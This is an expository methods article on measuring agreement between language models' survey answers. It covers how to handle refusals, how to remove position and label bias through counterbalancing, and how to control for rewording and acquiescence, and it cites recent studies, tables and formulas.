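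Researchers can also substitute answers for refusals. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals from its main analysis and then checks the result by replacing them with the most common response to the item. This is a useful check on a model's average score, but it can inflate agreement between models, because two models that refuse the same item may receive the same replacement and be counted as agreeing.

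### How dropping items changes the survey

Dropping refused items avoids inventing answers, but it changes which questions the survey covers. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (August 2026), Wightman, Bied and De Bie compared ten commercial models with respondents to the European Social Survey. They put each of 53 items to each model 20 times and used the model's most common answer. To compare the models on the same questions, they kept only the items that every model had answered at least once. This removed eight items, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions. The eight included questions about respondents' position on a left–right scale and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work.

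| Model | Refusal rate, all 53 items | Refusal rate, 45 kept items | Items never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 11.8% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 4.1% | 2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 11.2% | 11.4% | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0 |

One model's refusals can shrink the survey for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals alone would have removed seven of the eight lost items, although the DeepSeek and Mistral models answered all 53. The overall refusal rate also doesn't show which items a model refused. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Medium 3.5 had similar rates, but GPT-5.2 refused mostly on the items the researchers dropped, while Mistral Medium 3.5 refused about as often on the items they kept. Some of Mistral's refusals may be formatting failures, because the study's per-question counts combine refusals with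 invalid answers.

Removing the contested questions mostly lowered the models' agreement with European respondents, though one might expect it to rise. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.607 on the full set to 0.581 on the kept items, while Claude Opus 4.7's barely changed, from 0.746 to 0.745. The gap between the two models grew from 0.139 to 0.164. Wightman and colleagues caution that a model's exact score means little, because it shifts with the set of questions and variation in the model's answers. Their main results, which concern differences between social groups, were more stable.

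### Refusals that depend on the prompt

A model may also refuse a question in one version of a prompt and answer it in another. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four experiments on how people form political opinions. The original experiments varied what participants read first, such as arguments about a policy or the parties' positions. Ten models read the same material and rated their support for the policy. The researchers dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its expected answers were missing in any condition.

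Only three of the ten models gave enough answers in all four experiments. Of the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, four gave too few in at least two experiments. Missing answers varied more with the information in the prompt than with the model's developer. In an experiment on oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposed American immigration law, six models had high rates of missing answers in the control conditions, which gave no arguments or party positions. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to answer about fracking, while Claude 3 Haiku more often failed to answer about carbon nanotubes.

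Two models might both seem to refuse when a researcher asks a bare question, and both seem supportive once they have read some arguments. Any similarity among the three models that answered throughout may not extend to the seven that didn't. Length limits may explain some of the missing answers, since reasoning models struggled to answer within 1,000 tokens in early tests and the researchers gave them 2,000. But a length limit alone would not easily explain why so many answers were missing in the control conditions, where the models had the least to read.

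Refusals can also vary from run to run. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked models to answer as people with particular backgrounds. Over three runs, Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 107 of 627 personas, but refused in all three runs for only 17. Refusals were more common for teenage and very religious personas, so dropping the refusals would have removed more answers from those groups than from others.

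### Similar non-answers from models that behave differently

Jalal-Kamali's comparison of response modes, also from August 2026, shows why clarifying questions need their own category. He gave six models 100 writing requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Each request had a plain version and a version that pressed the model to adopt the unkind framing. The models then judged one another's replies blind, using six labels: full compliance, compliance with a disavowal, partial compliance, refusal with an alternative, flat refusal, and asking for clarification.

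| Model | Complied fully (plain request) | Asked for clarification (plain request) | Refused and offered an alternative (under pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96% | 2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 4% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 5% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 42% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35% | 60% | 91% |

Claude Opus 4.7 resembles Llama 3.3 and differs sharply from GPT-5 on the plain requests, but under pressure it resembles GPT-5 and differs sharply from Llama. A researcher who used only the plain requests and counted clarifying questions as refusals would find false agreement between Opus and Llama, concluding that both are reluctant to write unkind messages, and would miss the similarity between Opus and GPT-5.

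The results come from writing tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to questionnaires. The judges also agreed less about the plain requests than about the pressured ones (chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 against 0.89). Part of the tendency to ask for clarification comes from the requests themselves. Jalal-Kamali used the internal activity of a much smaller model reading the same text to predict which requests would lead Llama 3.3 to ask for clarification, with 72% accuracy against 50% by chance. He suggests that those requests were more ambiguous.

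### When a shared refusal is real agreement

Refusals are part of the behaviour that users encounter. If two chatbots consistently decline to say whether abortion should be legal, they share a policy, and a study of how chatbots affect public debate should count that as a similarity. Such policies can be stable. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) gave 13 models a new set of 262 prompts and found that their patterns of refusal hardly changed. They can also be specific to a subject. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the Chinese-developed models were 27 to 30 percentage points more likely to withhold help when a request involved collective action. The gap was this large whether or not partial answers counted as refusals, and general caution would not produce it.

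Two chatbots that both decline to take sides on abortion share a policy about answering the question, but they may not share a position on it. Similarly, two judges may both decline to discuss how they vote and still vote for different parties. It is accurate to report that both chatbots decline, but reporting that they have the same position on abortion would be false agreement.

Some shared refusals may reveal little about models' attitudes to the subject. The European Social Survey asks whether respondents would feel ashamed if a close family member were gay. A model has no family, so it could decline to answer without having any attitude towards gay people. People also skip awkward questions. For example, 14.9% of respondents did not place themselves on the left–right scale. Four of the eight items that Wightman and colleagues dropped were also among those that people most often left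 unanswered, so models may refuse the same items partly because of the items themselves. Missing answers from base models are even weaker evidence of attitudes, because these models often fail to follow the format.

Researchers can test whether a shared refusal reflects a policy by asking about the same subject in another way. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* found far more valid answers when the question did not ask for a direct exchange rate, and concluded that the refusal rate on one instrument does not reliably predict the rate on another. This is compatible with the stability in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, which varied the prompts but kept the same general task. A refusal that persists across formats, and applies equally to questions that favour either side, is good evidence of a policy of neutrality. If two models decline to criticise one party but criticise its rival,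 they may share a political preference that would be hidden by coding their refusals as neutral.

### What to report

A study should report the valid-answer rate for each model on each topic and sort the remaining replies into the five kinds in the first table. It should count cut-off replies separately, because a reply can hit the length limit and still contain a readable answer. A language model can do the first sorting. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, two judge models from different developers agreed moderately to highly with each other and with human labels on most features. That test covered only 100 replies, so a new study should also check a sample of its own replies by hand.

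Researchers should decide in advance how many times a model must refuse an item before it counts as refused. Wightman and colleagues kept an item if each model answered it at least once in 20 attempts, so a model that refused 19 times still counted as having answered. A stricter rule, such as requiring a valid answer in at least half the attempts, would remove more items, but the remaining answers would better represent the model. Running the analysis under both rules shows how much the results depend on the rule.

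For each pair of models, the study should publish four counts: items on which both answer and match, both answer and differ, only one answers, and neither answers. Readers can then calculate the bounds and most of the other figures themselves. They can also calculate the overlap of refused items, which is the number both models refuse divided by the number at least one refuses. The overlap is 1 if both models refuse the same 60 items and 0 if each refuses 30 that the other answers. If each model refused 60 of 100 items at random, they would share about 36 refusals, an overlap of 0.43, so a moderate overlap can occur without a common refusal policy.

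The study should list the dropped items and give the bounds next to the main result. For the first pair of models above, an accurate summary would be: "The models agreed on 90% of the 40 items that both answered. They refused the same 60 items, so agreement across the whole survey could be anywhere from 36% to 96%." Forced answers to the refused items can add information, but the study should report them separately.

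## Removing the effects of option order and option labels

A model can answer every question in the required format and still choose options for reasons unrelated to their content. It may pick an option because of its place in the list (position bias) or because of its label, such as the letter A (label bias). Most surveys print A first, so a model that keeps answering "A" could have either bias.

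The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means presenting the options in every order, or in a balanced sample of orders, and combining the answers. This cancels a bias towards answering A, but some ways of combining the answers do not remove false agreement.

### Telling position bias from label bias

To separate the biases, a researcher has to reorder the option letters and the option contents independently. A question with two options then has four versions. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer them.

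| Options as printed | Model that opposes the death penalty | Model that always picks the letter A | Model that always picks the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Favour; B. Oppose | B (oppose) | A (favour) | A (favour) |
| A. Oppose; B. Favour | A (oppose) | A (oppose) | A (oppose) |
| B. Favour; A. Oppose | A (oppose) | A (oppose) | B (favour) |
| B. Oppose; A. Favour | B (oppose) | A (favour) | B (oppose) |

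Most studies use only the first two versions, and the two biased models give identical answers to those. A study that uses all four can measure label bias as the share of answers that choose the letter A, minus one half, and position bias as the share that choose the first option listed, minus one half.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran this test on several families of base models, using 3,000 random arrangements of each question. Most questions showed both biases. Label bias was more common and persisted in large models, while position bias decreased more with model size. They suspected that models favour "A" because it often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the label B with I, another common first word, small models favoured I instead. Using less common letters such as R, S and N reduced label bias somewhat, but position bias then became much stronger.

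Earlier evidence also suggested that option labels bias models' answers. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on exam questions, where a wrong choice is easy to detect. Llama 30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was A and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. For GPT-3.5, shuffling the letters hardly changed how unevenly it performed across options. Removing the letters and asking it to write out its choice cut the unevenness from 5.5 to 1.0 percentage points. Neither telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order nor asking it to reason step by step helped.

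*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found the reverse of Zheng and colleagues' result. Three models received only the answer options of 400 legal questions, with the correct answer in each of four places in turn, and their bias was "positional first and token-dependent second". The models and task differed from those in the earlier study, so both results may be right. The literature review in *GYROval* concludes that researchers agree the bias can be large but dispute its direction.

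A researcher can cancel both biases without knowing which one is present by asking each question twice, keeping A first and B second but swapping the answers the second time. Each answer then appears once in each place and once under each letter. The full four-version test is useful for choosing a remedy, since removing the letters will do little for a model that tends to pick the first option.

### What adjustment did to 43 models

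Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' main experiment used 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about matters such as sex, income and health insurance. They put the questions to 43 models, with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, and read the letter probabilities. For each model and question, they calculated

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\bar{O} = \text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

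Here $\bar{O}$ is the model's distribution over the letters, averaged over the orders of the answers, and $k$ is the number of options. A model that follows the content scores 0, because each answer spends equal time under each letter. On a two-option question, a model that always picks A scores 0.5 and one that never does scores −0.5. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models of up to a few billion parameters, and about as strong after post-training as before. (A always came first in this experiment, so the figure includes position bias.)

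The researchers then adjusted the answers by averaging the probability of each answer, such as "female", over all possible orders of the options. They used at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models, to limit the cost.

The results are reported as normalised entropy, which is 1 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 0 when it puts everything on one. Before adjustment, larger base models had higher entropy, and entropy varied more between models than between questions. The entropy of human answers varies a great deal between questions. For example, people divide almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. After adjustment, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on nearly every question, whatever the model's size. Removing the bias also removed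 the differences between these models, because the bias had produced most of them.

Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but they still spread their answers more evenly than the American population does. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like whichever human group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census questions, in the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and in a set of international opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Within income, politics and religion, those are the groups whose answers are nearest to an even split.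 Several models may therefore seem to share the views of moderates when they have no consistent views on the questions.

The census questions ask for facts about an unspecified person, so an even spread of answers could be sensible. But that doesn't fully explain the results, because opinion surveys produced similar ones. The study is a weaker guide to current assistants because it relied on letter probabilities and its newest models were from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generations.

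Before the adjustment, two base models may look different only because one has a stronger A-bias. The adjustment removes this false difference but leaves both models with nearly even distributions, so a measure that compares distributions will score their agreement close to 1. It would be a mistake to report this score as evidence of shared values.

### How a fixed order creates agreement

Suppose two models choose between 100 pairs of outcomes and have opposite preferences on every pair. Both follow their preferences on the same 40 pairs and pick the option labeled A on the other 60, whichever outcome it stands for. Their measured agreement depends on how the researcher presents the pairs and counts the answers.

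| Method | Measured agreement |
|---|---|
| One order, the same for both models | 60% |
| One random order, drawn separately for each model | About 30% |
| Both orders, counting only choices that survive the swap | 0% of 40 pairs |
| Both orders, averaging each model's answers and comparing the averages | 60% |

If both models get each pair in the same single order, they disagree on the 40 pairs and agree on the other 60, where both output "A". Randomizing the order separately for each model halves this false agreement, because "A" then refers to the same outcome for both models only half the time. If each model gets every pair in both orders, the outcome it chooses changes with the order on the 60 pairs but not on the 40, where the models always disagree.

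The last row shows an error that a careful study can still make. On each of the 60 pairs, averaging gives both models a 50–50 split, so the models match perfectly. A correlation would avoid this particular error because, on every pair, one model's averaged probability for an outcome is 1 minus the other's, which makes the correlation −1.

The error can also hide agreement. If the models had the same preferences on every pair but one picked A on the 60 pairs while the other picked B, they would agree on 40% of pairs in a single order, but on 100% of the pairs where neither model's choice changed when the order was swapped.

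The researcher can't infer anything about the remaining pairs from the stable choices. The bounds from the previous section also apply here. In the original example, agreement across the whole survey could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this problem in recent models. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, with 40 answers per dilemma, half in each order. They then computed a common index of how firmly a model chooses:

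$$\text{extremity} = \text{mean over dilemmas of } 2\,|P - 0.5|$$

where $P$ is the share of answers that favour a given side. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, which a reader would normally take for neutrality. In fact, it had mostly given the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 11 of the 18. A model that answered at random would appear to do so on about 34% of dilemmas, so 9 out of 18 for Claude Sonnet 5 was too few to establish a bias.

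Some disagreements between models remained after the effects of option order and labels were removed. Won and colleagues counted a difference as real only when two models fell on opposite sides of 50%, each by more than 10 percentage points. Such differences made up 73% to 88% of the measured distance between Grok-3 and each of five other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no such difference with any model, but only because its choices did not depend on the content of the dilemmas. Counting only opposed choices would therefore have made it appear to agree with every other model.

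### Whether always picking A expresses indifference

The 100-pair example assumes that the models have preferences on the 60 pairs that their answers don't reveal. Mazeika and colleagues suggest instead that a model forced to answer "A" or "B" may settle on one letter to express indifference, because it has no other way to do so. If so, the 60% match after averaging would be real, because both models would be indifferent on the same pairs.

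Their example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. The letter therefore determined the answer only near the amount at which the two outcomes seemed about equally good.

They also tested the idea across many models. They fitted a score to each outcome twice, once from answers averaged over both orders and once without averaging, and checked how well each set of scores predicted choices they had held back. Averaging improved the predictions markedly. This fits the indifference explanation, but a bias that overrode a weak preference would produce the same improvement, because averaging would remove that bias too.

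*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports the link between order effects and weak preferences. The study offered models pairs of financial options in both orders and counted how often position alone determined the choice.

| Kind of pair | Choices fixed by position |
|---|---|
| One option was better on both risk and return | 0% (of 1,260 comparisons) |
| One option had a higher return and a higher risk | 14% |
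| The two options had equal value on a scale fitted to the model | 42% |

A weak preference is still different from indifference. Let $c$ be a model's lean towards outcome $x$ and $b$ its lean towards the letter A, both in log-odds (the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement). If the leans simply add up, the log-odds of answering "A" are

$$L_1 = c + b \quad \text{when } x \text{ is option A}, \qquad L_2 = -c + b \quad \text{when } x \text{ is option B}$$

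and therefore

$$c = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}$$

Suppose a model answers "A" with probability 0.9 when $x$ is option A and 0.7 when $x$ is option B. Its most likely answer is "A" both times, so it looks indifferent. But $c$ is about 0.67, so without the letter bias it would choose $x$ about 66% of the time. A survey that recorded only the most likely letter would miss this preference, and could not show whether two models that favor "A" in both orders have the same preference or opposite ones.

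Reasoning also changes the result. When Won and colleagues let DeepSeek-V4-Flash reason before answering, the share of dilemmas on which it kept to one letter fell from 100% to 22%, and its extremity score rose from 0.06 to 0.63. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 61% to 39% when they switched from Anthropic's command-line program to its API, and to 22% with reasoning turned on. This suggests that repeating one letter does not always mean indifference, since most of these dilemmas should then have remained undecided. But reasoning might also create a preference the model did not have before, and Won and colleagues do not treat the later answers as its true values.

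In some models, the order bias does much more than break ties. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) studied models that shop on a user's behalf and found that all of them strongly favoured the first product when prices were equal. In price-sensitive models, a price difference of at most 3.2% outweighed this preference. The difference had to reach 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two small models, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. Interpreting the last result as indifference between the products would imply that these two models are also nearly indifferent to paying almost double.

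The indifference explanation is plausible for strong models and closely matched options, but researchers have to check it for each model. One check is to improve one of the two outcomes slightly, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the money. If the model soon begins to choose by content, it was probably close to indifferent. If it keeps giving the same letter, the survey has not measured its preference.

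### How far models share the same bias

Mazeika and colleagues found that, on five randomly chosen pairs for which the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o usually leaned towards option A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards option B. A survey with one fixed order would have recorded the two models as disagreeing, even though neither had much of a preference.

In STONIC, Chetvergov and colleagues found a significant order effect in all 18 configurations with enough usable answers. Ten leaned towards A and eight away from it. The share of A answers ranged from about 39% for Llama 3 8B to 66% for Ministral 8B. Models from the same developer did not always lean the same way. The post-trained Granite 3.3 8B leaned towards A by 11 percentage points, while its successor, Granite 4.1 8B, leaned away by 6. Zheng and colleagues had also found no consistent pattern among models of different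 sizes trained on the same data.

A short calculation shows how much agreement leans of this size could create. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the two models' shares of A answers, each minus one half. If their preferences are unrelated, both see the same shuffled order and their leans fall on different questions at random, they will match at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2e_1e_2$$

Two models with the strongest lean in STONIC, 0.157, would match about 55% of the time instead of 50%. If both always picked A on the same questions, they could match up to 66% of the time. A model with the strongest lean towards A and one with the strongest lean away from it would match about 46% of the time. These errors partly cancel across many models, but for any one pair they can be larger than the difference being studied.

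Other tests of recent models give mixed results. *PerSo* (2026) asked 15 models to choose between two persuaders in random order. Twelve models picked the first 45% to 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. The direction of the bias can also change within one model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first-listed answer by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer openly, but towards the last-listed one by 23.3 points in a yes-or-no format. A correction measured in one format may therefore make the bias worse in another.

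A small average effect can hide many changed answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated three answer options, including "unknown". Using a single order would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, yet the answers to 7.8% of the questions switched between "unknown" and a substantive option depending on position. These switches hardly affect a model's average score, but they matter when comparing two models question by question.

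Researchers cannot borrow a correction from human surveys either. People who read a list tend to favour the options near the top. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) reversed the options in 271 Pew questions and collected 50 answers per version from each of nine models. They also tested for four other biases known from human surveys. No model followed the human pattern on all five, and every model's answers shifted in response to misspellings that do not affect people's answers.

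### A counterbalancing procedure and its cost

Showing $n$ options in every order takes $n!$ versions of the question, which soon becomes too many. Rotation takes only $n$ versions. The researcher moves the last option to the top and repeats this until each option has appeared once in each position. Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of $n$ orders with this property worked about as well. Rotating the contents and the labels separately takes $n^2$ versions and lets the researcher distinguish position bias from label bias.

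| Options | Every order | Rotation | Contents and labels rotated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 25 |

Rotating the options would break the sequence of a scale that runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so the natural choice is to present it forwards and backwards. On a five-point scale, the middle option stays third in both orders, so researchers can fully shuffle the options in a small subsample to detect a lean towards the third option or the letter C that reversal would miss.

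The following steps suit a survey that compares several models. The sample sizes are rules of thumb.

1. Use the same prompt, language and reasoning setting for every model, and record the program through which each model receives the questions. Won and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, set to reason as much as possible, did so on about 78% of prompts in English but only 21% in Korean.

2. On about 30 questions, rotate contents and labels separately. This shows which bias each model has and whether a different set of labels would help.

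3. In the main survey, show every model both orders of each pair, or all $n$ rotations of a longer list. If a study already samples each question repeatedly, it can divide the samples among the orders at no extra cost.

4. For two-option questions, record a choice as stable only if the same content wins in both orders. Chetvergov and colleagues score a stable choice as +1 or −1 and a choice that flips as 0, and they keep the zeros in the average.

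5. For each pair of models, report how many stable choices match, how many differ and how many questions lack a stable choice from at least one model. Do not count two flipped choices as agreement. Beside these figures, give the share of questions on which each model kept to one letter, and the share expected from random answers.

6. Take a sample of the questions without a stable choice and ask them again with reasoning turned on, or with one outcome made slightly better. If token probabilities are available, calculate $c$ as well.

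7. If a judge model sorts free-text answers into categories, shuffle its list of categories too, since a judge can also have a position bias. This may change little. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, averaged five shuffled orders when GPT-4o mini identified the stance of a text, and accuracy improved only slightly.

The number of requests per model is the number of questions times the number of orders times the number of samples per order. For 100 two-option questions with ten samples in each order, that is 2,000 requests per model, or 40,000 for 20 models. With four options, the 20 models need 80,000 requests if the options are rotated through four orders, and 480,000 if all 24 orders are used. Reading token probabilities requires only one request per order, which reduces the total for two-option questions from 40,000 to 4,000. STONIC also used one answer per order, at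 a temperature of zero, so its 6,080 pairs needed 12,160 requests per configuration.

PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, rotates the options on only a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and estimates from them how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of content. On the remaining questions, it divides each letter's probability by that estimate and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, and the estimates are 0.7 and 0.3, the corrected probabilities are about 0.39 and 0.61, so the preferred answer changes from A to B. With 5% of questions rotated, 1,000 four-option questions take 1,150 requests, compared with 4,000 for full rotation.

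PriDe assumes that the bias is about the same on every question, so researchers should estimate it again for each format and subject. It also needs token probabilities or many samples. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt from GPT-3.5. For commercial models that return only text, GYROval concludes that changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy.

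## Varying the wording, the direction of the statements and the subject asked about

Swapping the answer options doesn't change the question, so two models may still give matching answers because they react alike to one phrase, because they agree with any statement, or because both describe a typical AI assistant when the question asks about "you". Researchers can check for these effects by rewording the questions, reversing the statements, and asking about AI assistants in general instead of the model.

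### Rewording and reformatting

Prompt layout alone can change a model's answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the capitalization, punctuation, spacing and numbering style of prompts for 53 tasks with right answers. They tried ten random layouts per task on several LLaMA 2 and Falcon models. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. In one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Larger and instruction-tuned models still showed the effect.

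Accuracy across layouts correlated only weakly between models, so changing the layout could change which model scored higher. When either the 13B or the 70B version of LLaMA 2 led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout about 14% of the time.

The correlation between models determines which kind of error a fixed layout causes. Suppose that changing the layout moves each model's score with a standard deviation of $s$, and that these movements have a correlation of $r$ between two models. The gap between their scores then varies with a standard deviation of

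$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If $s$ is 5 points, this is 7.1 points when $r$ is 0 and 3.2 points when $r$ is 0.8. Weakly correlated effects therefore tend to create false differences, because a fixed layout may happen to favour one model. Strongly correlated effects can create false agreement if they push both models towards the same answer. The weak correlation that Sclar and colleagues found suggests that false differences are more common than false agreement, but they measured accuracy, not values, and their models are now old.

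Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran a similar test on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They changed the questions in ten ways, including adding typos, substituting synonyms, paraphrasing, removing the "don't know" option and reversing the list of answers. Nine models answered each version 25 times, which made 167,400 simulated interviews.

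The researchers called a model fully robust on a question if the distribution of its answers stayed exactly the same. When they reversed the list, Gemini 1.5 Pro met this standard on 69% of questions, Llama 3.3 70B on 50% and Llama 3.2 1B on none. Larger models were generally more robust, but paraphrasing affected all nine models. The standard is strict because a model that answers inconsistently can fail it even when the wording stays the same. The smaller models also answered repeated questions less consistently.

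All nine models also chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The difference ranged from 5% more often to about 20 times as often. Because all the models share this bias, it is likely to create false agreement, unlike the mixed biases in the previous section.

Many of the answers that change when a question is reworded move only a short way along the scale. *The Generation Gap* (2024) used eight prompts for each of 249 World Values Survey questions and found inconsistent answers on 56.3% of the questions. Yet on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the responses fell on one option or its neighbours. Counting only exact matches would exaggerate the effect of wording here. However, Röttger and colleagues found that rewording the Political Compass Test produced outright contradictions.

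### When scores move but the ranking holds

A change may move every model's score but leave the models in the same order. *GYROval* (September 2026) tested this with 224 short situations, each offering two acceptable actions. Half measured whether a model favours personal freedom and equality over obedience (the emancipative axis), and half measured whether it favours secular over religious authority (the secular axis). A model's score is the share of its choices on the emancipative or secular side.

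The situations cover every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight narrower values. The model's role is to advise someone, act as an agent, choose on a person's behalf, or judge another person's behaviour. Twenty models answered in English at a temperature of zero, and eleven also answered in Russian and at a higher temperature.

The researchers ranked the models separately under each condition and measured how well the rankings matched with Kendall's W. If $m$ conditions each rank $n$ models, and $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks, then without ties

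$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

W is 1 if all $m$ conditions give the same ranking, and it averages $1/m$ if the rankings are random. For example, suppose one condition ranks three models 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2. The rank sums are 2, 5 and 5, and their squared deviations from the mean of 4 add up to 6, so W is 12 × 6 / (4 × 24) = 0.75. Random rankings would average 0.5 with two conditions, so 0.75 indicates less agreement than it might seem to.

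| What changed | Conditions | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis | Average W by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 |
| Language | 2 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 |

All of these values are well above chance, although the scores changed a lot. Across all models, the model made emancipative or secular choices 57.3% of the time when it acted as an agent and 79.7% of the time when it judged someone else, a difference of 22.4 percentage points. The difference between the highest and lowest themes, family and science, was 20.7 points.

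The ranking was most stable at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. Part of this movement comes from using different situations for each role. On the secular axis, the average rank correlation between roles was 0.347, but even a perfectly stable ranking would have reached only about 0.559.

The agreement between two models can change even when the ranking is stable. When judging other people's behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second option (usually the emancipative or secular one) 88% of the time, and the Russian model GigaChat 2 Max 84%. As agents, they picked it 79% and 52% of the time. A survey that only asked models to judge other people would have made these two look much more alike than they are when they act. Models also match more often by chance when they pick the second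 option at high rates. Two models that choose independently at the average rates would match on about 51% of items as agents and 68% as judges.

The role alters what the question means, so a change in the answer could reflect a real difference between how a model behaves as an agent and as a judge. Deployment context can also change the utilities that researchers fit to a model's choices. The study used only one prompt template, so it does not show whether the ranking would hold if the prompt were reworded. *GYROval* cites two earlier results on rewording, both from tests whose questions have right answers. Mizrahi and colleagues found W below 0.55 across prompt templates on 10 of 25 tasks, while the PromptEval study found that rankings averaged over many subjects hardly changed across 100 templates.

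Option order is a more serious problem because the main experiment never swapped the two options. The emancipative or secular choice came second in 129 of the 141 items where a word-based check could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role and theme, and this consistent bias would keep its rank stable. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but no record of its size survives. The researchers plan to repeat part of the study with the options in both orders.

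### Reversing the statements

A model can get a coherent value profile on a survey by agreeing with every statement. Suppose a survey measures support for tradition and independence by having models rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Models P and Q answer 4 to any statement, regardless of its content, while model R moderately supports both values.

| Statement | Value | P and Q | R |
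|---|---|---|---|
| People should keep up the customs of their community. | Tradition | 4 | 4 |
| People should drop old customs that get in their way. | Tradition, reversed | 4 | 2 |
| People should make their own decisions in life. | Independence | 4 | 4 |
| People should let others guide their important decisions. | Independence, reversed | 4 | 2 |

If the survey contains only the first and third statements, all three models score 4 on both tradition and independence. To score the reversed statements, the researcher subtracts the answer from 6, so that disagreeing with one counts as support for the value. With these statements included, R still scores 4 on both values, but P and Q score 3.

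But P and Q still have identical profiles, which could pass for a shared moderate position. The researcher has to look at the raw answers to see that both models agreed with two opposing statements. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two tendencies with a pair of formulas. Let $F$ be a model's average answer to the ordinary statements about one value, $V$ its average answer to the reversed ones before rescoring, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. Then

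$$\text{support} = m + \frac{F-V}{2}, \qquad \text{response bias} = \frac{F+V}{2} - m$$

P and Q have a support of 3 and a response bias of 1, while R has a support of 4 and a bias of 0. The previous section used a similar calculation to separate a preference for an outcome from a tendency to choose the letter A.

The same reasoning applies across a group of models. If the models differ mainly in their support for a value, those with a high $F$ should have a low $V$, so the two averages correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in response bias, the correlation is positive.

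Meyer and colleagues tested this with a 300-item personality questionnaire, using answers from 20,993 people and 56 post-trained models. Ten of the models were commercial, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. They estimated that response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations for models stayed positive when these five were excluded.

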